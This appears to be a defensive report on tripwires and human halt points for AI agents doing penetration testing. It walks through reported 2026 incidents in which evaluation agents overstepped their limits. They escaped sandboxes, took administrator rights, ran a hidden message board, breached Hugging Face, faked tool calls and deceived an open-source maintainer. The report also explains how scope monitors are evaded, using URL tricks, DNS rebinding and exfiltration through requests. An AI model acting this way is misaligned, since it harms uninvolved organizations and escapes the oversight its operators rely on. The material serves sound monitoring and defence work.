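# Real-time tripwires and human halt points for AI agents running offensive security tasks

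## What may an AI agent do in an authorized attack test?

Offensive security means attacking computer systems with their owner's consent to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Companies have paid people to do this for decades, and language models are now taking over a growing part of the work. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 research papers on the subject from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. It can scan a network, break into a machine on it and write up the result without a person typing any of the commands. But the owner's consent covers only some machines and some methods, so whoever runs the agent needs a way to notice when it goes beyond them, and a person needs a way to stop it.

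The oldest form of the work is the penetration test. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this as a test in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. They often launch real attacks on real systems and data, and they usually look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one would. Systems sometimes break in the process. According to NIST, experienced testers can lower that risk but never remove it.

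The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's rulebook for testing banks and other financial firms, describes red-team exercises as broader than penetration tests, which often examine a single system in isolation. In a TIBER-EU exercise, the testers copy the methods of the criminals or states most likely to attack that particular firm, and they target its staff and procedures as well as its machines. They work on live production systems for at least twelve weeks, and the firm's defenders do not know about the test.

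An AI developer or a government institute runs a capability evaluation to measure how well a model can hack, usually with some of the model's safeguards switched off. The intended target is normally a practice system. Most of the 81 papers that He and colleagues reviewed used simulated labs or "capture-the-flag" platforms, which are collections of hacking puzzles that each contain a hidden secret string, the flag.

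### How an agent works through a test

In early systems, the model could only suggest commands, and a person typed them in and pasted the results back. In an agent, software called the harness does both jobs. It gives the model the goal and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a tool call, a proposed action such as a command or a web request. The harness runs the call with whatever credentials and network access it has, then adds the output to the record. The model uses the output to propose the next call, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness ends the run.

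The model therefore never accesses the network directly, and a check in the harness can examine each call before it runs. But a single call may start a script that opens hundreds of connections, and the check covers the script as a whole rather than each connection.

In an invented example, a client authorizes a test of the machines at addresses 10.0.5.10 to 10.0.5.30 and puts its payroll database, at 10.0.5.40, off limits. The agent's first tool call is a port scan, which probes each machine in the range to learn what services it offers. The scan finds a web server at 10.0.5.12 with an administrator's login page. The agent proposes trying the manufacturer's default password, the harness sends it, and the server returns the administrator's dashboard. The agent then saves the name of the account it has entered, which is enough proof of access to show the client the flaw.

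Now suppose the dashboard also displays the password to the payroll database at 10.0.5.40. The client has expressly forbidden logging in there, but doing so would take almost the same command as the login a minute earlier, and it is the obvious next step for a model whose goal is to find out how far an intruder could get. Situations like this arise from the method itself, which NIST describes as a loop in which each successful attack leads to a new round of discovery. The list of things an agent could reach therefore keeps growing after the client has signed.

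An agent can also go wrong much earlier. Andrew Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, built an agent at home and asked it to map the weak points of Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice website he had installed on an isolated network. The agent did its reconnaissance on the public copy of Juice Shop on the internet, because its instructions didn't establish which copy he meant. He fixed this by restricting the agent to a range of addresses. It also invented plausible results when a step failed, so he made it return the raw tool output next to every conclusion. One home experiment can't establish a failure rate, but the invented results are a good reason to build a monitor on the harness's record of events rather than the agent's own account.

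### Why general safety filters fit badly

A general safety filter refuses harmful requests and harmful output, so it would refuse to carry out an attack test. Sprocket Security's *A safety framework for autonomous offensive security agents*, a whitepaper from a company that runs such agents commercially, compares this to "a smoke detector that refuses to detect smoke". The company would instead check whether the agent took the right harmful action, in the right proportion, and left evidence of it. Its example is SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a website's database. Reading a little data is enough to prove the flaw exists, while deleting a table adds no further proof and may seriously disrupt the client's work.

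An agent may act only within the test's scope, meaning the systems, accounts, data and techniques that the authorization covers. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and Dawson, 2026), a study from the security company dreadnode, notes that the same tool call can be in or out of scope depending on its target and context, and that no fixed policy can list the cases in advance. According to *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect such limits, a genuine flaw found on an excluded machine counts for nothing at best, and at worst the agent has committed a crime by finding it. *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing*, an article by another vendor, XBOW, names the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act as laws that might apply, and warns that legal exposure can begin before the agent does any obvious damage. Ownership is a further complication, because a company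 may own an application but not the cloud service or shared server it runs on.

Fixed rules are still useful. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wants every such agent to have a blocklist it cannot bypass, covering destructive commands such as those that erase a whole directory or drop a database table. Blocking these commands is nearly always right on a client's production server. But NIST also expects testers to remove the tools and files they have left on a client's machines, which requires deleting things. Even a simple rule therefore works better when the harness can check which machine and whose files a command will affect.

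### Rules of engagement, and how people stop a test

Human testers learn what they may do from the rules of engagement, the written agreement for each engagement (one authorized test, with a client, a period and a purpose). Under NIST's definition, this document authorizes the team to carry out defined activities without asking for further permission.

The agreement lists, by address, the systems the team may attack, and separately lists those it must leave alone. NIST calls the second list the "exclude list" and gives a payroll database as an example. If someone else owns part of the network, that owner usually has to consent in writing too. Before starting, testers should look up who owns any public address they have been given. The agreement also sets the hours of work, often evenings for a busy site. It lists permitted and forbidden techniques, describes the forbidden ones unambiguously,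 and states whether testers may create, change or run files. It covers how they store, transmit and destroy the client's data. It gives the addresses the attacks will come from, so that administrators can tell the test from a real intrusion. Finally, it lists contacts, the criteria for halting the test, and the process for restarting it.

The ECB suggests that TIBER-EU contracts prohibit red teams from destroying equipment without authorization, making uncontrolled changes to information, attacking out-of-scope systems, or blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees.

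For an agent, someone has to turn all this into a form that software can check. The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), first requires a platform to specify and validate its rules of engagement, then covers address ranges and domain names. It devotes 26 of its 173 requirements to enforcing scope. Addresses and hours are easy to put in this form, but a clause like "Do not disrupt the business" is not, and a human tester would phone someone to ask about it.

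In tests run by people, the client can define the end point in advance. NIST describes tests that stop once the team reaches a certain level of access, or when the next action would cause damage, since by then the team has shown that the damage is possible. If testers gain administrator rights on a critical system, they should notify the named contact immediately. If something breaks or they find a real intruder, NIST recommends that they stop until the organization has dealt with the problem and approved a restart. In many cases, testing pauses only on the systems involved in the incident.

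Under TIBER-EU, the few people inside the firm who know about the test form a control team, which the ECB allows to order a temporary or complete halt at any time if they fear damage to a system. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) asks for a leader with a mandate to take full control of the testing process, direct access to senior management, and a deputy available at all times. Testers who want to depart from the agreed scope go to this team. The control team also watches the defenders. If the defenders are about to shut down critical servers to stop what they take for a real attack, or someone files a police report, the leader should step in and pause the test. During the attack phase, the ECB expects the leader to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on this work and each other member 8 to 16.

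The ECB requires testers to report at least weekly and strongly recommends a daily meeting. That takes a lot of attention, but it suits the pace of human testers. An agent can scan, log in and move on to another machine between two such meetings. The arrangement also relies on testers to recognize when they have reached a boundary and stop on their own. XBOW argues that when an agent runs the test, the platform has to enforce that decision. XBOW sells such a platform, but its argument holds because a contact who can stop the test is no use unless something prompts the call.

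### Tripwires, gates and halt points

A tripwire is a condition that software checks while the agent runs. When the condition is met, the software raises an alert or blocks an action. Examples include a destination address that is not on the client's list, an account that has gained administrator rights, and more than ten megabytes of data leaving the network. An instruction telling the agent to stay in scope is not a tripwire. Sprocket Security distinguishes controls in code, which operate outside the model's decisions, from controls in the prompt, which the model may not follow after a software update or when a target's web page contains text written to mislead it.

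A gate is a tripwire that checks a tool call before the harness executes it and can refuse the call. The check may be a simple comparison with a list of addresses, or a judge, which is a second language model that assesses whether the proposed call is in scope. In the invented case above, a gate with the client's list would stop the login to the payroll database. It would have had little basis for stopping the login at 10.0.5.12, because nobody knew what rights that password carried until the dashboard loaded. Some violations become visible only in the result. A web request to a permitted server can also end up at another company's domain if the server redirects it. Operators therefore also need tripwires on outputs and network traffic, and must accept that these will go off after the first step has happened.

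A halt point is a moment when the agent waits for a person's decision or when a person can stop it. That person is usually the operator, who supervises one or more agents during an engagement and responds to their alerts.

A tripwire can trigger one of four responses, chosen separately from the tripwire itself. With an alert, the harness runs the call and tells the operator, who may not look in time. With a block, the harness refuses that one call and reports the refusal to the model, which continues and may try another way to get the same result. With a pause, the agent takes no further steps until a person answers, and the record of its work is kept so that it can resume. Termination ends the run permanently. The control team's "temporary or complete halt" covers pausing and termination. Blocking has no close counterpart in the human arrangements, since people do not usually have a colleague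 refusing their individual actions. It takes little effort when the rule is clear, and no one has to be available. A pause suits cases where the rule is unclear, but it leaves the agent idle and interrupts a person. Vendors differ on which actions should trigger a pause.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Any such monitor will sometimes be wrong, in one of two ways. A false alarm is an alert on an action that was in fact permitted. A missed violation is a forbidden action that raised no alert. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, 10 of which break the rules, and a monitor sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

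| | Real violation | Permitted action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| No alert | 2 | 970 | 972 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 8 out of 28, or 29%. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all actions that are violations, here 1%. Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure, because this monitor classifies 978 of 1,000 calls correctly, while one that never raised an alert would classify 990 correctly.

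A monitor's precision depends heavily on how common violations are. For *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell and colleagues had professional penetration testers label 4,897 tool calls from tasks designed to tempt agents out of scope, and 7.7% were violations. If the monitor in the table kept the same recall and false positive rate but violations were this common, about three in four of its alerts would be correct instead of fewer than one in three, simply because there would be more violations to find. Precision measured on such tasks will therefore probably overstate a monitor's precision on a well-behaved agent.

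The violation rate also depends on whether a study counts runs or calls. *ScopeBench* counts whole runs, so it would record a run of 200 calls with one forbidden login as a violation. Counting single calls would give that run a violation rate of 0.5%.

### Client engagements and capability evaluations

Most public evidence of agents exceeding their limits comes from capability evaluations. In 2026, for example, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute acted against real outside systems or people. Evaluations differ from client engagements in ways that affect how far this evidence applies to client work.

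In an engagement, a client has given signed permission to test particular systems, and a contact can stop the test. The agent needs access to live machines because those are what the client wants tested. *ScopeBench* notes that such agents run mostly outside sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running software safely), on systems that often have no duplicate, so mistakes harm a third party rather than the agent's developer. In an evaluation, the evaluator usually owns the target and relies on the sandbox to set the limits of the scope. If the agent escapes the sandbox, the owners of the systems it attacks have not agreed to a test. They don't have the rules of engagement or a number to call, and have no reason to think the attack is a test.

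The purpose also differs, because an evaluator wants to know the most a model can do and may remove safeguards to find out, whereas a client wants a list of flaws and an undamaged network. *ScopeBench* tests whether agents stay within a stated scope. It runs each scenario once without a scope, to measure ability, and once with one, after which a judge reads the complete record for any call outside the scope. When the only path to the goal lay outside the scope, *ScopeBench* estimates that agents left the scope in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. These rates differed a good deal even between models of nearly equal skill, so a client cannot assume that a model with a high capability score will stay in scope.

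Those percentages are not forecasts for client work, because few clients set a task that an agent can complete only by breaking the rules, and a commercial agent should have its safeguards on. But a client's network holds things that a practice target often lacks, such as working passwords to other systems, connections to suppliers, and machines that someone forgot to put on the exclude list.

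## What happened when agents attacked the wrong targets in 2026?

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents undergoing capability evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked systems whose owners had not agreed to any test. All three organizations later published accounts of the incidents. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings over two months and let the work continue or restarted it. Anthropic noticed nothing until it searched its old records in July, about three months after the first incidents. AISI's agents had been misbehaving for up to three days when an alert went off, and staff shut everything down within an hour of it.

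### OpenAI's warnings, May to July

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a particular software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal server running Artifactory. Many of them shared one login to it.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces it to training runs. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that needed Google Drive files it couldn't open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent missing a different file used the server to post a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found notes like this and wrote their own, and Artifactory became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some of them were using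 the server to reach the internet.

Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw other agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't describe any decision that followed.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a flaw that gave them administrator rights on Artifactory, and they created administrator accounts for themselves. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, which is a port scan across many machines. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

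OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Tracing the sweep to a hacking test may have made it look harmless. A port sweep on an ordinary company network suggests an intruder, but agents in a hacking evaluation scan machines all the time. The test would explain why the agents were scanning, but not why they scanned OpenAI's own research network, which the ExploitGym tasks did not ask them to attack.

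The run went on for eight more days. By 29 June the agents could run their own code on Artifactory, and late on 4 July they overloaded it until it stopped working. The outage led to a second investigation, and on 5 July responders found an unauthorized account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they brought up a replacement, removed the shared login from new work, and blocked the route the agents had used. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

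The server repair was fast and fairly thorough, but it did not address the agents' habit of looking for a way out. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had described it on 27 June.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents regained internet access on 8 July through a different flaw in the rebuilt server. The same day they set up a new message board, this time writing their messages as folder names.

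Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files that they exchanged between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

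The attack went through several stages:

- On 9 July, agents took over a practice-hacking application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. They used it as a base outside OpenAI's network.
- On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.
- Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal its own passwords and keys. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's production machines.
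- By 12 July, they had administrator-level access to parts of several internal systems, less than 13 hours after running their first command there. They then copied private benchmark data.
- On 13 July, they copied source code, until Hugging Face cut them off.

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet. The agent then bypassed the controls through Artifactory, which an agent can do when nobody follows up on a block. OpenAI reports no alert from the blocked attempt or from anything else the agents did between the restart and 19 July.

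Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the attack as an attempt to steal answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Many had concluded, often correctly, that their task was impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks without attacking anyone.

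Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents often recognized that they were outside their authorized scope. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided the attack was malicious and didn't join. But knowing the scope wasn't enough to keep agents within it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

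The investigators' findings also complicate the advice to build monitors on the harness's record instead of the agent's own account. Some agents replaced part of the software that ran their commands, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, all of them obvious small tests as far as the investigators could tell. OpenAI's report states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive, which is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Either way, a harness's record can be trusted only if the part that records runs outside any machine the agent can take over.

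This investigation has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they caught those agents making mistakes. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards and response from the investigation, so OpenAI is the only source for the decision of 27 June.

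Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intervened during the attack. The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but they suspect that an outside process stopped the agents.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the company's own AI with detecting the break-in. Language models separate real threats from noise in the company's security signals, and a correlation between several signals exposed the attack. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later technical timeline, reports that several security systems produced signals but the alerts were given too low a priority, so nobody connected them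 while the attack was running.

Both accounts could be true if the correlation came late. The attackers got their first secrets early on a Saturday and were still active on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this did not happen reliably before.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. According to noze, 7,677 of them fell on 11 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to hold material from ExploitGym and a related benchmark. Schneier asks why the US authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped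 onto the internet.

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests connected with Artifactory. Agents running a different internal model had found keys that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to become administrators again. That day, agents also broke into OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five to six hours after the alert.

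On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, which it had already done during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this discovery as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Six runs, from three incidents, had ended in unauthorized access to real organizations. The earliest dated from April.

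All six cases involved capture-the-flag exercises in environments supplied by an outside company, Irregular. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, and the prompt set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

The first incident happened because Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online, and broke into it. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the company was real, but it did not stop. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway. Buchanan's home-built agent had made the same kind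 of mistake with Juice Shop, a name that also fitted two systems.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 read fictional setup instructions telling new developers to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library where programmers around the world get Python code. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get an email address. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then found an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically scans new packages. Claude's code stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.

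Early in the run, Mythos 5 recognized that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, and called this "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was not real, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. It was the only one of the three models that stopped on its own, but it did so only after breaking in. Anthropic says the results are consistent with newer models behaving better but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

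Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of this at the time. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account hadn't noticed either. PyPI's security systems caught and removed the malicious package, but that did not alert Anthropic, which told PyPI about the incident only after its own review. A company running agents therefore can't rely on victims to alert it.

The review was quick once it began. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day, identified the three incidents on the second, and began contacting the victims on 27 July. Anthropic had to check every run because only about one in 23,500 contained a break-in. A random check of 1% of the runs would have had roughly a 6% chance of including any of the six that did.

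### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is the British government body that tests advanced AI models. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, by running seven models on them 122 times in total. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

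In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities, and used those identities to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding assistants, run harmful code. One agent left public notes for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

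The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

On the morning of 28 July, the AISI security team's general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Within minutes, the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity, and it found the malicious code change. AISI then declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it ended every run and isolated the machines.

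That is the best response of the three, but it also depended on luck. The alert was about Tor, and the agent could have lied to a maintainer over an ordinary connection instead. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran, and acknowledges that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

### How much the test conditions explain

As is usual in capability evaluations, all three organizations had switched off some safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic say those safeguards would have caught or blocked much of what happened, so the incidents, like *ScopeBench*'s percentages, do not predict what would happen in client work. The incidents are better evidence about detection, because the security teams involved were skilled and knew they were running hacking agents.

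The tasks also put pressure on agents to go out of bounds. In OpenAI's own testing, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. In two of the three Anthropic incidents, the agents went looking elsewhere after failing to reach the intended target. At AISI, errors in some prompts led agents to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules. This fits the high rates *ScopeBench* measured when the only path to the goal was out of scope. But some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly, so the tasks don't fully explain the behaviour.

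Clients cannot remove the danger just by avoiding impossible tasks, because breaking into a well-defended network is impossible or close to it. If the client has fixed its flaws, an agent told to break in will run out of permitted options, which is when these agents started looking elsewhere.

The agents differed in what they believed about their surroundings. Many of OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was outside their task. Anthropic's had been given false information, and for most of each run they treated real companies as part of the exercise. AISI can't yet tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. The false prompt supports this, although Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing a real company. The distinction matters less for tripwire design,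 because connecting to a company that never agreed to a test is a violation whatever the agent believes.

Anthropic's and AISI's rates aren't comparable. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122. AISI counted attempts as well as successful break-ins, and it gave its agents open internet access and a hard task. Anthropic's figure covers a much wider mix of evaluations.

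### Missed signals and unheeded ones

The table lists each point at which someone could have stopped the agents.

| Case | Signal | Who saw it | Decision | How long the agents went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May | Message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | None reported | About six weeks, until the outage |
| OpenAI, 27 June | Port-sweep alert | On-call responders | No need to stop the run | Eight days |
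| OpenAI, 5 July | Server outage | Incident responders | Repair the server, restart on 7 July | On the internet again by 8 July |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Several security signals | Its security team | Cut off access | About two and a half days after the first breach |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Unusual identity requests | Incident responders | Stop the evaluation | Under six hours |
| Anthropic, April onwards | None noticed before the July review | Reviewers, from 23 July | Stop all cyber evaluations | Nobody interrupted the six runs |
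| AISI, 28 July | Tor traffic | Security team, then evaluators | Stop all runs | Up to three days before the alert, under an hour after it |

Some of these were failures of detection. Anthropic had no one watching its runs in real time, AISI had nothing designed to recognize an attack on an outsider, and OpenAI reports no alert during the attack on Hugging Face. Better tripwires could have helped in each case.

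More sensitive monitoring would not have helped on 27 June, because the responders already had a correct alert and decided that the run could continue. The monitoring tool had raised the alert within a day of the agents becoming administrators, and the responders had traced it to the right source and understood how the agents were using the server. They seem to have lacked a rule that removed their discretion, such as one requiring a halt whenever an agent attacks a machine outside its task. NIST similarly advises human testers to report at once when they gain administrator rights on a critical system. OpenAI's agents had gained such rights on Artifactory the evening before the alert. OpenAI has since promised to define which behaviours require escalation and who may pause a test.

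AISI's staff faced an easier decision because they had found an agent trying to plant malicious code in a stranger's project, which was clearly not part of the exercise. On 27 June, the only visible victim was a server that OpenAI itself ran. Early signs of trouble are likely to be similarly ambiguous, even though stopping at that point would do the most good.

The 5 July repair falls somewhere in between. Responders acted on the outage within hours, but they treated it as a software flaw. They closed one route, and the agents found another about a day after the restart.

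AISI also had a warning from an incident at OpenAI, which announced on 21 July that agents in a hacking evaluation had broken into another company. AISI's agents began attacking outsiders four days later, on 25 July. They had open internet access, so they didn't need to escape first. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

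Stopping the run on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from new runs, started after the restart, and used a different flaw to get out. Acting on what OpenAI's own team saw in May might have helped more, because OpenAI could then have corrected the training as well as the server. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July were running a model it had trained while the first board and the internet access were still available. During part of that training, the model probed its surroundings more and more often because doing so sometimes earned it a reward.

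## How can a monitor detect a wrong target, privilege or data transfer?

In the 2026 incidents, agents connected to machines outside their task, made themselves administrators and copied data out. A monitor can look for all three events by splitting each action into four parts and checking each part against what the client authorized. The parts are the actor (the agent and the account it is using), the operation (such as reading, changing or logging in), the object (such as a file, record or account) and the destination (the machine that receives the request).

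A monitor can detect some violations from the destination alone. In the invented test from earlier, the client put the payroll database at 10.0.5.40 off limits, so any login there breaks the rules. But in one *ScopeBench* task, the agent has an ordinary helpdesk account and must find out whether that account can read a restricted ticket. The agent may request the ticket, but it may not call an internal function on the same website that reassigns the ticket to its own account. The two actions involve the same actor, ticket and website and differ only in the operation, so an address list would miss this violation and probably many others. Of the benchmark's 30 tasks, five concern accounts and roles and three concern other customers' data on a shared system, while only two involve moving from one machine to another.

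*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison has to happen outside the model, because an instruction in the prompt doesn't filter what the harness executes. Such an instruction can fail when the model loses track of what it learned earlier. The paper calculates that with a context window of 200,000 tokens (units of text) and 28,000 new tokens per phase of a test, the oldest records start dropping out at about the seventh phase. If the agent learns in the first phase that a certain machine belongs to a supplier, the harness should store that fact.

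Noumi and colleagues instead propose a "mediator" that takes every tool call through the same steps. It logs the request, checks the target against the scope, checks the remaining time budget, rejects arguments that hide another target, and runs the tool with a deadline. They prove that no call it runs this way can violate scope, even if an attacker controls the model. The proof is short because the mediator, by definition, runs only calls whose target is in scope. The proof therefore assumes that the mediator can identify the true target of each call, which is the difficult part.

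Rule checks like these are fast. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured about 24,000 decisions a second, and the agents' average running time changed by less than 7%. Those agents handled airline bookings, but comparing an address with a list should not take longer in a penetration test.

### Wrong targets

To check a web request, a monitor has to get from the text of the tool call to the machine that will actually receive it:

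1. **Find the destination in the call.** The address portal.client.example@other.example leads to other.example, because web software treats everything before the @ sign as a username. Many tools also accept 167773480 as another way of writing 10.0.5.40. The monitor should convert every destination to one standard form before comparing it with anything.
2. **Compare the name with the client's lists**, starting with the exclude list.
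3. **Look the name up.** The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into numerical addresses, and the monitor should check the resulting address as well as the name.
4. **Connect to the address it has just checked.** If the tool looks the name up again, the answer may have changed, and whoever controls the name can change it on purpose. This trick is called DNS rebinding.
5. **Start again for every redirect.**

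A gate in the harness can do the first two steps by reading the call. The other steps happen on the network, often several times within one call, so they belong in an outbound proxy, a server that all the agent's traffic must pass through. A firewall blocks any traffic that would bypass it. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how the security company contains its own hacking agents, partly with a proxy that looks up each name once and connects only to the address returned.

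Suppose a client authorizes a test of portal.client.example, and the agent proposes to fetch that site's help page. The gate finds the name on its list and lets the call run. The proxy resolves the name to an address the client has confirmed and forwards the request. The client's server replies with a redirect to client.helpdesk.example, a support site that another company runs. The agent's web tool follows the redirect automatically within the same tool call, so the gate doesn't check it. But the new request must also go through the proxy, which doesn't find the name on its list. The proxy alerts the operator and refuses the connection, so nothing reaches the support company. Without the proxy, the agent would have a login page with the client's logo on it, and its next call might well be a password attack on a company that never agreed to a test.

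Agents do stray from their assigned targets in commercial work. Shah reports in *How Aikido secures AI pentesting agents by design* that agents that follow a link to X or Reddit sometimes assume they are still on the client's site. In another case, an agent followed a test application's behaviour towards the client's production systems, and Aikido's network controls blocked the request. The head of Aikido's AI penetration testing says 5% of agents "aren't always sensible". Shah doesn't explain where that number comes from, and Aikido sells these agents, so the cases are better evidence that the problem occurs outside laboratories than of how often it does.

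A strict list will also block many harmless requests, because ordinary web pages load fonts, scripts and images from other companies. Vendors make exceptions for these. Escape's *AI Pentesting Scope*, the documentation of another commercial service, describes a strict mode that limits tests to the listed addresses. This mode still permits read-only requests to any host whose name contains "cloudfront.net" or "cloudflare.com", among others, and to any path ending in a common file type such as .js or .png. These exceptions let pages display properly, but Amazon gives names under cloudfront.net to many different customers, so an agent could read other companies' files there. An agent can also use a read-only request to send out stolen data by writing the data into the address it requests.

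Agents sometimes need to reach hosts that they must not attack. Aikido's *Safety Measures* gives the example of a login page that agents need to enter the application under test. The network boundary lets agents connect to the page, and only an instruction tells them not to attack it. On such hosts, a proxy could enforce more of the boundary by allowing only a normal login and blocking anything else, such as hundreds of password guesses.

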